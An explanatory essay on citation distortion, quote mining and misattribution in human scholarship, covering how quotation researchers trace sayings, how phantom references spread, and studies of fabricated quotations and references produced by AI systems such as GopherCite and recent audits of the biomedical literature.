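# Citation distortion and quote mining in human scholarship, and what they teach about checking evidence supplied by AI

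## What a citation promises and how it can mislead

A citation points readers to a source that the writer offers as support for a statement. Scholars cite earlier studies, lawyers cite earlier rulings, and campaigners quote experts and opponents. Citation distortion means citing in a way that gives readers a false idea of the evidence. One form is quote mining, in which a writer quotes someone's real words without the context that changes their meaning, so that the person seems to share the writer's view. Both practices existed long before AI systems, and people developed ways to catch them. Medical researchers compared references with the cited articles, and legal publishers kept indexes of overruled cases. The same checks are now useful to anyone reading an AI system's answer with links or quotations.

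Most readers take citations on trust. Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues (2021), in *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies*, report second-hand a survey in which only 4% of published scientists regularly checked the citations in articles they read. A reader who sees a quotation with a reference assumes that the named person used those words, that the cited work exists, and that the passage has the same meaning in its original context. They also assume that it supports the claim, that nobody has since withdrawn or overruled it, and that it fairly represents the rest of the evidence. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even when the others are right. The examples below are invented.

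| What the reader trusts | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The source said this | Misattribution, or altered words | A fundraising letter credits Florence Nightingale with a motto that an advertising agency wrote last year. |
| The source exists | Phantom reference | A leaflet on garlic and sleep cites an article that no journal ever printed. |
| The source meant this | Quote mining | An engineer writes "The bridge is unsafe for lorries over forty tonnes", and a campaigner quotes "The bridge is unsafe". |
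| The source supports the claim | Unsupported claim | An article says that a drug helps children and cites a trial that enrolled only adults. |
| The source still stands | Overturned or retracted authority | A lawyer relies on a ruling that a higher court reversed two years earlier. |
| The source represents the evidence | Selective citation | A review cites the three trials in which a tea lowered blood pressure and omits the nine in which it did not. |

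The following sections take these failures in turn.

A writer can keep five of the promises and break the sixth. The campaigner's four words about the bridge would match the engineer's report word for word, and the tea review might describe each of its three trials perfectly. Some promises are also harder to check than others. Anyone with a search engine can usually find out whether an article exists. Checking whether a quotation has lost its context takes a copy of the source and some patience. The nine missing trials are harder to find, because nothing in the review indicates that they exist and the reader has to search for them.

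A citation can fail to support a claim in more ways than the table lists. Ngatuvai and colleagues include cited articles that reached the opposite conclusion, never mentioned the fact, or studied a population to which the claim does not extend. A cited article may also only repeat an earlier article's claim, so the belief spreads without new data. The European Association of Science Editors' *Journals should police citations* (2009) summarised a BMJ editorial which argued that authors can copy one another's bad citations until they produce "bias, amplification, and invention". The editorial accompanied Greenberg's study of one such citation network.

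### Quotation, citation and "quotation error"

Quoting ordinarily means giving someone's exact words, so anyone can check a quotation against the source letter by letter. When a writer paraphrases a source instead, whoever checks the citation must judge whether the paraphrase is fair.

Medical researchers give "citation" and "quotation" their own meanings. De Lacey, Record and Wade (1985), in *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?*, examined six journals and separately counted faults in the reference itself, some bad enough to stop a reader from identifying the source at once, and references in which the citing author had misquoted the original author. Later researchers kept this distinction. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, reserve "citation inaccuracy" for technical slips such as a misspelled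 name or a wrong page number. They use "quotation inaccuracy" for a claim that misrepresents its source, even if the citing author used no quotation marks. The usage is probably a matter of convenience, because "citation error" was taken for wrong names and pages and researchers needed another label for wrong content.

Baethge and Jergas give examples of a major and a minor error from the 1985 study. In the major error, some authors stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. In the minor one, another author wrote of "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Baethge and Jergas's pooled estimate is that about one in six quotations in the medical literature is wrong to some degree. The term has also spread beyond medicine, for example to a study of *Science*,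 *Nature* and three other general journals, reported by Times Higher Education in *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020).

Researchers disagree slightly about what counts as a citation error. An author may cite a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. The finding may be accurate, but many researchers still count the citation as an error because the reader does not find the original claim there and the people who produced the data get no credit. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, separates content errors from source errors and classifies improper indirect citations as source errors.

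A quotation error rate also measures only part of what can go wrong, so a literature with no quotation errors could still mislead readers about the evidence. The earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), excluded references so faulty that researchers could not trace their sources. Its figures would therefore leave out a phantom reference. In 2025 Baethge and Jergas explicitly set aside selective citation, and they noted that an author can correctly quote a work that is not itself valid.

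### Error, negligence and intent

A reader can establish an error by comparing the two texts, for example if the article gives 42 patients and the source gives 40. Negligence is harder to establish because it depends on what the author did. The author may have copied the reference from another paper's list without opening the source, or may have read the source carefully and misunderstood it, and the printed error may be the same either way. Intent depends on what the author knew and wanted, which a reader usually can't see. Even the campaigner who wrote "The bridge is unsafe" may have found the sentence already shortened in a newspaper.

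Baethge and Jergas write that authors can misquote a source innocently because they are under time pressure, forget to update the references when revising a manuscript, or misinterpret the source. They think even major errors can occur "without ill intent". This is professional judgement based on their experience of writing, reviewing and editing, and it gives no figure for how many errors are innocent. Ngatuvai and colleagues likewise avoid assuming intent when they call selective citation a problem "whether purposeful or subconscious".

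If all of a writer's errors favour the same side, or if the writer repeats a misquotation after a public correction, accident is a poor explanation. Even then, the writer may sincerely read every source as confirmation. For most purposes the reader can leave the question of motive open, because a claim loses the support of a misreported source whatever the writer intended. The claim may still be true, as Baethge and Jergas point out, and may have better evidence elsewhere. Motive matters more when the reader is deciding how far to trust the same writer's other references.

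### AI systems that supply their own evidence

A language model is a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. It can give a fluent but wrong answer, and a person who does not know the field may have no way to tell. One remedy is to have the system supply a quotation or a link with each answer. The evaluator, the person who judges the answer, may be an ordinary user or a paid rater whose verdicts the developers use to train the system. The hope is that an evaluator who could not have answered the question can still tell whether a short passage answers it.

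*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which built GopherCite on top of a language model called Gopher. The system sent the user's question to Google Search, read the pages returned, and wrote several candidate answers, each with a claim, a page title and a quotation. A second model, trained on human judgements, scored the candidates, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. If that score fell below a chosen threshold, the system could answer "I don't know" instead.

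The researchers used software to keep quotations exact and human raters to judge whether the evidence supported the answers. When the model was writing a quotation, the software restricted its output to exact strings from the retrieved page, so it could not invent or alter the words. Raters decided whether an answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was "supported", meaning the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true. They also chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers used 33,242 of these rated pairs to train the scoring model.

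*GopherCite* (2022), DeepMind's announcement by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, includes an example of how a supporting quotation helps an evaluator. When asked how often Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, plain Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage with the years 1932 and 1980. A person who knows nothing about the Olympics can check GopherCite's answer in a few seconds.

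Raters judged GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions, compared with 83.5% for reference answers prepared by people. For questions that asked for an explanation, the figure was 67%. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which it scored worst, the results rose to 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. The test sets were small, at 115 and 121 questions, and the system dates from 2022, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate current systems are.

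The more lasting finding, which Menick and colleagues state in their abstract, is that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They also ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions and fictions. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% of them plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers without quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also stated that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and supported this with a genuine quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

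The researchers traced part of the gap to the training data, which had not dealt with satire, metaphor and fiction. The raters' comments suggest they could see that such claims were not literally true, even where they marked them as supported. The researchers blamed the rest on the format, which requires the system to quote a source. Many web pages repeat the slogan that Red Bull gives you wings, but few state that it doesn't, so the system has little to quote for the true answer.

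GopherCite's design ensured two of the six promises, that the page existed and that the quoted words were exact. Raters judged a third, whether the quotation supported the claim. The other three had much weaker protection. The scoring model received only the passage GopherCite had selected, because the researchers wanted it to have the same information as a user, so a passage could have scored well even if it was contradicted in the next paragraph. Menick and colleagues also acknowledged that a cited study may look convincing to someone who does not know that several others failed to replicate it. They suggested adding a second system to search for quotations against the claim. They did not try to guarantee that a quotation reflected the model's actual reason for its answer, and GopherCite wrote the answer before the supporting quotation.

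Developers now sell the idea as a product feature. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, explains that the software divides a user's documents into sentences and returns the exact passages offered as support for each claim, so that the user can verify the answer. Another version of the documentation states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee covers only the location of a passage, so the evaluator still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The programmer Simon Willison called the feature a form of fact-checking because a user can confirm that the quoted text came from the documents. That check is useful, but it is narrower than "fact-checking" suggests, since the documents themselves may be wrong.

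Here the user chooses the documents, so they know the documents exist and have some idea of what is missing from them. Deep research systems, which search for sources and write long reports, make that choice themselves, so the evaluator has all six promises to check. Developers now make citing part of how they train these systems. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model whose four possible actions are thinking, using a tool, answering and citing. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the training reward includes a score for the quality of the citations behind each claim and a larger score that another language model gives by comparing the report with a list of criteria. Automated scoring then does much of the evaluator's work during training, and a human evaluator may first see the evidence in the finished report.

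A reader can easily be reassured by a citation and never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed participants a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. Participants trusted the answers more when citations were present, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. The researchers recorded who checked but did not describe assigning anyone to check. Checking may therefore have lowered people's trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

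## Finding out who first said a quotation

In 2017 the Republican National Committee marked Abraham Lincoln's birthday by posting a saying attributed to him that began "In the end, it's not the years in your life that count". There is no evidence that Lincoln said or wrote it, according to MPR News' *'Hemingway didn't say that' (and neither did Twain or Kafka)* (2017). Quotations like this usually circulate without a book, speech or letter that a doubtful reader could check them against.

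Quotation researchers start with the words and look for who first printed them. Fred Shapiro, a librarian at Yale Law School, edited *The Yale Book of Quotations* (2006) and its successor. Ralph Keyes wrote *The Quote Verifier*. Gregory F. Sullivan, a former computer science researcher at Johns Hopkins University, runs the website Quote Investigator and wrote *Hemingway Didn't Say That* (2017) under the pen name Garson O'Toole.

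### How investigators search

An investigator begins by collecting variants, because quotations change as people repeat them. In a University of Maryland search exercise, the line to be found was "The best search one can do today is the search for excellence". President Lyndon Johnson had called the search for excellence "the noblest search of today", so searching for the whole sentence would miss his version. Searching for a short phrase such as "search for excellence" is more likely to find it.

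The next step is to look for the earliest appearance of each variant in archives of dated text, mainly newspapers and scanned books. The *Oxford Dictionary of Quotations* used to list "Justice delayed is justice denied" as a saying of the late twentieth century. Shapiro's introduction to his second edition, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The New Yale Book of Quotations Is Published (Post 2 of 3)*, reports earlier uses found in databases. William Gladstone used the words in a speech about Ireland on 16 March 1868, a Mississippi newspaper had printed them on 23 November 1838, and a close variant appeared in a book of 1815.

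A search result is only a lead, since its date may be wrong. Nunberg, in *Google's Book Search*, found a guide to the internet that Google Books dated to 1939 and credited to Sigmund Freud. The American Historical Association found its own annual report for 1942 dated 1861, 23 years before the association existed. Errors that large are obvious, but small ones can easily go unnoticed, and an error of one year can change which source appears to be first. In an exchange about a saying credited to Albert Einstein, Steinbok (2010), in *Everything should be as simple as it can be, but not simpler*, accepted that a snippet dated 1949 came from a magazine issue of June 1950, which O'Toole had checked on paper.

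Investigators therefore want to see the whole page, together with the page that gives the title and date. In *Request Help Verifying Quote*, O'Toole (2025) asked other researchers for images of both to check a remark in Hesketh Pearson's book *Common Misquotations*. He admitted that this might seem like overkill, but called inaccurate or fabricated citations "the bane of quotation research". The book had no printed date, but O'Toole found that a Melbourne newspaper had discussed it on 22 December 1934, so it existed by then.

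The investigator also compares the dates with the supposed speaker's life. The baseball player Yogi Berra supposedly said "Nobody goes there anymore; it's too crowded". Shapiro (2017), in *Wall Street Journal Review of Garson O'Toole Book*, notes that a Wisconsin newspaper printed nearly the same joke in September 1941, when Berra was 16, and that a New York paper had a version in 1907. Edmund Burke died in 1797, but the earliest known text crediting him with the line about evil triumphing when "good men do nothing" dates from 1920. A late date does not rule a speaker out, because letters and notebooks can surface long after a death, but someone should then be able to produce the document.

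Finally, the researcher reaches a verdict, which is often a matter of degree. Shapiro's dictionary uses "Quoted in" before the oldest publication known to contain the words, and "Attributed in" where there is substantial reason to doubt that publication's claim. Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640K of computer memory "ought to be enough for anybody" is labelled "Attributed in", with a 1993 magazine as its source. Keyes sometimes divides the credit. According to *Book tackles origins, paths of history's famous quotations*, he credited Montaigne with the thought behind Franklin Roosevelt's line about fearing "fear itself", Francis Bacon with improving it, and Roosevelt with the final version, with help from Thoreau.

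### A saying traced from Twain to Swift

A reader asked O'Toole whether Mark Twain wrote "A lie travels around the globe while the truth is putting on its shoes". The reader had not found it in any of Twain's books. Quote Investigator lists the appearances of the saying that O'Toole and other researchers found, with a source for each.

The earliest link O'Toole found between Twain and the quotation is in a New York trade magazine from February 1919. Its columnist wrote "Mark Twain once said" and named no book or speech. Twain had died in 1910. The *Denver Post* credited him in February 1921, and a 1987 collection of his wit includes a version marked "Attributed".

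The saying was much older. Charles Spurgeon, a popular London preacher, used it in a sermon in April 1855 and called it an old proverb. By then American publications had credited it to Thomas Jefferson (1840), to the Virginian John Randolph (1844) and to the Chinese (1846). The version with boots first appears in the *Portland Gazette* of 5 September 1820: "falsehood will fly from Maine to Georgia, while truth is pulling her boots on". The newspaper used quotation marks but named nobody, so the writer was probably repeating something familiar. In 1821 the editor of the *North American Review* credited the saying to Fisher Ames, a Massachusetts politician who had already died.

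The versions O'Toole found from before 1820 do not mention boots. In a sermon from a 1787 collection, falsehood carries its tales "to every corner of the earth" while truth lags behind. The researcher Bonnie Taylor-Blake identified the earliest source, a November 1710 article in *The Examiner* in which Jonathan Swift wrote, "Falsehood flies, and the Truth comes limping after it".

O'Toole credits Swift only with the sentence he wrote in 1710. He concludes that Spurgeon popularised a version he did not create, and sees "no substantive support" for Twain or for Winston Churchill, who is also often credited. It is still unknown who introduced the boots. Taylor-Blake told PolitiFact that Swift himself might have adapted the metaphor from an earlier form now lost, though she thought this not very likely. In 2015 another reader reported an 1820 pamphlet that already credited Ames, but could find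 nothing like the saying in Ames's writings. O'Toole published the message with a note that he had not double-checked it.

### How words move to a famous speaker

O'Toole's book names ten "mechanisms" that produce misquotations and misattributions. Qatar Tribune's *That Wasn't Twain* summarises all ten and traces one case to which several may have contributed.

Many websites credit Anton Chekhov with the remark that "any idiot can face a crisis" and that ordinary daily life is what exhausts people. The scholar Corey Robin, quoted by Alexander in *Who Really Said That?*, searched for the line and found plenty of hits, but none named a play, story or letter. A reader brought the line to O'Toole in May 2013. He found it through Google Books in a 1971 theatre textbook, which he then read in full in a university library. Its editors said that the line came from a 1950s Hollywood film written by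 Clifford Odets, whom they described as Chekhov's chief heir in America. O'Toole (2013), in *Who Really Said That?*, proposed that somebody misread this passage and credited the line to Chekhov. The earliest credit to Chekhov that he found dates from 1981, ten years after the textbook, which is consistent with his explanation.

O'Toole calls this textual proximity, in which a famous name near the words gets the credit. More than two years later, a reader pointed him to *The Country Girl* (1954), a film based on an Odets play. Bing Crosby's character says, "Just about anybody can face a crisis. It's that everyday living that's rough." O'Toole could not find the line in a 1951 edition of the play, so he changed the attribution again, to George Seaton, who wrote the screenplay. The shift of credit from Seaton to Odets looks like real-world proximity, in which someone connected with the true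 author gets the credit.

A quotation can be credited to someone merely because they are famous. O'Toole calls Twain, Einstein and Churchill "hosts" for remarks by lesser-known people, and Keyes calls such famous names "flypaper figures". For example, the sociologist William Bruce Cameron used "Not everything that counts can be counted" in a 1963 textbook. Pruitt, citing O'Toole's book, reports that nobody seems to have linked it to Einstein until the mid-1980s, some thirty years after his death.

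In "capture", the better-known person did say the words, but someone else said them first. The sports broadcaster Dan Cook was long credited with "The opera ain't over until the fat lady sings". According to the Yale Daily News, Shapiro traced it to Ralph Carpenter, a Texas Tech sports official who used it two years before Cook.

Repetition also simplifies the wording, which O'Toole calls synthesis and streamlining. Churchill offered "blood, toil, tears, and sweat", but people remember "blood, sweat, and tears", as The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Said It?* notes. If the author's name is forgotten, the words may become a proverb. Donald Trump once quoted an "Irish proverb" about forgetting false friends, and journalists quickly attributed it to a Nigerian man. Vice's *All Your Favorite Famous Quotations Are Fake* reports that they were wrong too, and that O'Toole found a probable source in a 1936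 poem by Levi Furbush.

People can also credit a quotation to the wrong person because two names are similar, or because they take a character's lines in historical fiction for the real person's words. O'Toole's remaining categories, concoction and ventriloquy, involve new wording and are easy to confuse with simple misattribution.

### Wrong name, hardened paraphrase, invented words

Misattribution means crediting real words to the wrong person. Ventriloquy happens when someone sums up another person's idea in a new sentence, and later writers quote that sentence as the other person's own words.

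A paraphrase of George Orwell came to be treated as a quotation. In a 1945 essay he wrote that people who "abjure" violence can do so only because others commit it for them. In 1993 the columnist Richard Grenier wrote in the *Washington Times* that, as Orwell had pointed out, people "sleep peacefully in their beds at night", and do so "only because rough men stand ready to do violence on their behalf". Grenier did not put the words in quotation marks. Lighter (2011), in *Rough men stand ready*, found the sentence credited to Orwell as a full quotation in 1998. Last March the Orwell Society was still answering the question of whether he said it, in *Did George Orwell Say* (2026). The quotation is fairly close to Orwell's thought, but it isn't evidence of his wording or tone.

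Fabricated words are harder to classify because the label implies that whoever made them up meant to deceive. O'Toole's "concoctions" include inventions with no provable motive. In a passage quoted by TeleRead (2017), he writes that deliberate forgery "is difficult to prove" and that most of the errors in his book came from accidents. The book's title comes from the claim that Ernest Hemingway won a bet by writing a six-word story, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". According to Shapiro's review, similar tales go back to 1906, and no link to Hemingway appears before 1989. O'Toole (2017), in *Concoctions*, traces the link to John De Groot's 1989 play *Papa*, so historical fiction probably contributed to the misattribution as well.

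In journalism, a checker can sometimes ask the writer where a quotation came from. In 2012 Michael Moynihan reported in *Tablet* magazine that he could not find sources for several Bob Dylan quotations in *Imagine*, a book on creativity by the American science writer Jonah Lehrer. Lehrer first claimed to have seen unreleased interview footage, then admitted that he had lied. He said that some of the quotations did not exist, and that others were unintentional misquotations or improper combinations of real ones. Moynihan's failed searches had given him reason to ask, but it took Lehrer's admission to establish what had happened. Lehrer resigned from *The New Yorker*, and his publisher withdrew the book.

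### Why a failed search proves less than an earlier speaker

A search may fail because the person never said the words, because the investigator used the wrong variant, or because nobody has scanned the right newspaper. When the Royal Mint put "Good books are warehouses of ideas" on a coin honouring H. G. Wells, two Wells scholars could not find the line in his writing. According to a report quoted by The Fallacy Files, another author, Eleanor Fitzsimons, then solved the puzzle.

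Failing to find a quotation is stronger evidence that a person never said it when the search covers most of what they left behind. In *D-Day +79*, Langworth looked for the "rough men" line in digital scans of 80 million words by and about Churchill and did not find it, which is good evidence that the line isn't Churchill's. Failing to find a quotation from a minor politician whose speeches nobody recorded would mean very little.

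An earlier printed source is stronger evidence because anyone can inspect it, and later discoveries can only push the origin further back. The 1907 joke about the crowded restaurant or resort rules out Berra as its inventor, but leaves open whether he ever said it.

The person who supplies a quotation should be able to say where it comes from. Until they do, the reader has no reason to accept the attribution, so in practice the investigator does not have to prove that the named person never said it.

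### Quotations supplied by AI systems

AI systems also produce quotations that nobody said. For the 2025 report *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, BBC journalists reviewed answers from four assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to 100 questions about the news. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% had altered wording or did not appear in the cited article. Developers have since replaced the models involved, so this figure is poor evidence of today's rate.

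Professional writers can pass on such quotations. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article after the software developer Scott Shambaugh objected that he had never written the words it quoted from him. The site's editor said an AI tool had generated them. Shambaugh's real words were on his public blog, and searching it for any of the invented sentences would have found nothing.

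This check takes very little effort when the source text is available. A program standardizes spacing and quotation marks, then searches for the exact string, so it catches even a single altered word. For example, a 1794 book quoted Alexander Pope as writing that a letter can "waft a lie from Indus to the Pole", but the word in Pope's poem is "sigh", not "lie". GopherCite could not have made that change because it could copy only exact strings. A person still needs to check a failed match, since a scanning error or a different edition can cause one.

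A successful match does not establish who first said the words. An AI system could perfectly quote the 1971 textbook's sentence about idiots and crises, and it would match even though the textbook misquoted the film and probably named the wrong writer. Matching against Chekhov's own works would also be difficult, because he wrote in Russian and the English wording depends on the translator. To accept the attribution, an evaluator needs the speaker's own text or a dated record by someone in a position to know. When an aphorism has only a famous name attached, dropping the name is usually quicker than looking for that evidence.

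## Checking that a cited work exists

Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch emeritus professor of statistics, was reading an Elsevier journal's instructions to authors when he noticed a reference to an article apparently by a former colleague. The article was "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications* for 2000. He could not find it. The colleague's name was Van de Geer, not Van der Geer, the second author seemed to have published nothing else, and a real journal with almost the same title had started only in 2002. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format their own. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) report in *The mystery of the phantom reference* that the Web of Science citation database listed 398 publications citing the made-up article in October 2017.

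Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of management, worked out how citations of the nonexistent Van der Geer article had spread. Nearly 90% of the citing papers came from conference proceedings, about two thirds of those from an Elsevier series called Procedia. She then found one conference's submission template still online, and its sample reference list included the article. Authors were supposed to replace the template's text with their own, but some had evidently forgotten to delete the reference. Fewer than 0.5% of Procedia papers contained the mistake, but the series had published nearly 85,000 papers.

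Forgetfulness doesn't explain every citation of the phantom. Harzing could open 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that supposedly cited it, and eight of those used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject. She suspected a software bug combined with numbered references, which make a wrong citation harder to notice. In *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) counted more than 500 citations and found eight recent journal articles that used the phantom as support.

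A phantom reference can also come from mixing up real works. Gerard Salton was a leading researcher in information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. Many authors credit him with the vector space model, which represents documents and queries as lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. Some cite a nonexistent 1975 overview called "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval". In *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote*, Dubin (2004) showed that people who cite it have usually mixed up two real articles from 1975, neither of them an overview of the model. Salton's own colleagues made the mistake, and it appears in a few of the last papers that list him as a co-author. Dubin blames a common assumption that somebody must have described the model in print around 1975, although Salton did not publish his full account until 1989.

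Once a reference to a nonexistent article is in print, other authors can copy it from one reference list to the next. They will not find out that the article does not exist unless they look for it.

### Estimating how often authors copy references

Misprints give a rough measure of how often scholars copy references from other papers' reference lists. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury examined references to a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of about 4,300 references, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Authors working independently from the original would rarely make the same mistake, so Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that most had copied it from an earlier reference list.

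There were T = 196 misprints, of which D = 45 were distinct, so at least T − D = 151 authors repeated somebody else's error. If the other 45 all consulted the original, the share of citers who did so is R ≈ D/T, or about 23%.

Assuming that everyone who made a new misprint had seen the original is generous, since people can also mistype a reference while copying it. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) reaches nearly the same answer without this assumption. The 151 repeats mean that other authors copied each new misprint about 3.4 times on average. If they copy correct references just as often, each reference taken from the original also produces about 3.4 copies, so about one reference in 4.4 comes from the original, which is again 23%. The full formula also allows for new misprints during copying. It is R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D), where N is the total number of citations,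 and it gives 22%.

For twelve well-known papers, mostly in physics, the formula gave results from 11% to 58%. When the researchers pooled simulations of all twelve and assumed the same share for each, the median estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that the true share was below 34%. They conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations.

Some repeated misprints have other explanations. The 2002 paper mistakenly stated that a four-digit page number with one wrong digit could take 10,000 forms, when the correct number is about 36. The 2011 paper uses a more realistic figure of just over fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. At that rate, chance would produce the most common error about four times, far short of the 78 times it appeared. Some authors had repeated their own misprint in later papers, and allowing for this raises the estimate from 23% to about 29%.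 The citation database had introduced other errors. When the researchers checked 88 supposed misprints in the original articles, 16 of the references were correct.

A more serious objection is that an author may read a paper and still copy its reference from another paper's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that a reader has little reason to do this, and that anyone who follows a misprinted reference to the original will probably notice the error. But a physicist may have read a famous paper years earlier, or found it by its title, and then copied the page number for convenience. The 2011 paper concedes that nobody can rigorously prove that copiers did not read the original. The misprints are good evidence of where authors got the reference but much weaker evidence of what they had read. Phantom references avoid this difficulty because nobody can have read an article that does not exist.

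### Invented references in recent papers

Language models can produce phantom references without copying anyone. When a model writes references without looking them up, it combines plausible titles with real researchers' names and well-known journals. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst. These rates are for unchecked output, and authors may remove many of the invented references before publication.

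In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of the biomedical literature as a letter to *The Lancet*. They scanned about 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Many references include a PubMed identifier, the number that the medical index PubMed assigns to an article. Their software compared each of these references with the PubMed record for its number. It filtered out mismatches caused by differences such as abbreviated titles, then searched four databases for the remaining cited works. It classified a work missing from all four as fabricated, and a real work with the wrong identifier as an ordinary error. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million verified ones, in 2,810 papers.

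That is about one reference in 24,000 on average, but the rate has risen steeply. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The share of affected papers grew about tenfold. The widely reported twelvefold rise seems to refer to the number of fabricated references, which went from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. Most affected papers had only one or two, but in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

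The audit probably missed many more fabricated references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that it excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. An invented article has no identifier, so the software would have examined it only if the reference included another article's number or a made-up one. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers estimated precision (the share of flagged references that were fabricated) but not recall (the share of all fabrications that they caught). Precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may be genuine works. The audit could not determine who or what invented the rest, but likely sources include AI tools and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers.

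In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found a much higher rate. They took 111 million references from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and from three sites for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They searched scholarly databases for each title. Some searches always fail because the text is garbled or the source is obscure. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and the researchers attributed the increase to AI. By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% on the biology site bioRxiv, 0.39% on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% on the social science site SSRN. Assuming the trends continued to December, they estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, a total inferred from the rise in failed searches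 rather than counted from confirmed cases.

A rate of 0.27% is about one reference in 370, compared with one in 24,000 in the Lancet audit. Timing explains part of the gap, because the Lancet average includes 2023, when fabrications were rarer. Even at the Lancet audit's rate for late 2025, the gap would be more than tenfold. Much of the rest may come from references without PubMed identifiers, which Zhao and colleagues included. But they also attribute to AI anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of blogs. They did find more unmatched references in fields and papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports their explanation. The Lancet figure should be treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate conservative, but it is less certain because it depends on the earlier rate of unmatched references staying the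 same.

*GhostCite* reports 739 invalid references, confirmed by hand, among 2.2 million in papers from AI and computer security venues, or about one in 3,000. The share of papers with an invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. Lawyers have also cited invented court cases.

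Editors and reviewers do not reliably remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted pasting ready-made reference entries without checking them. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

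### How to check a reference

Many journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that should lead to the publisher's page, and following it is the quickest way to start checking. Mindwise's *From how to write to how to cite* includes a DOI link for "The art of writing a scientific article" that leads only to the message "DOI not found". Even if a DOI works, the reader needs to compare the title on the page with the one in the reference, since a false reference can carry another article's DOI.

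The next step is to search for the exact title, preferably in several databases. A result may show only that someone else cited the same nonexistent work, because Google Scholar has entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that they could not link to any real publication. Databases had similar problems before language models. In a dataset that Simkin and Roychowdhury used, 5,735 of the 24,295 apparent papers from *Physical Review D* were misprinted references. A record from the publisher or a library catalogue is better evidence than an entry based only on citations.

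If the title search is inconclusive, the reader can check the named authors' publication lists. A familiar name is little reassurance. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references.

The reader can then look up the volume and page in the journal, which settles the Salton reference. The bibliography site BibBase lists *A vector space model for information retrieval* by Salton, Wong and Yang (1975), in *Communications of the ACM*, volume 18, issue 11, pages 613–620. The authors, journal and pages are real, but the article printed there is *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing*. A reader who stopped at the BibBase record would accept a title that doesn't exist. Searching only a database of genuine titles might lead a reader to call the reference a fabrication and miss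 the real article.

Finally, the reader should open the document itself. This confirms that it exists and makes it possible to check whether it supports the claim.

### False alarms

As with quotations, a failed search proves little by itself, because the work may be an old book, a technical report, or an article in a journal that the databases don't cover. Identifiers are also unreliable, so a citation to a real article can have a dead link. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, cite Rao and Callison-Burch's test of reference entries for 931 papers, in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate field.

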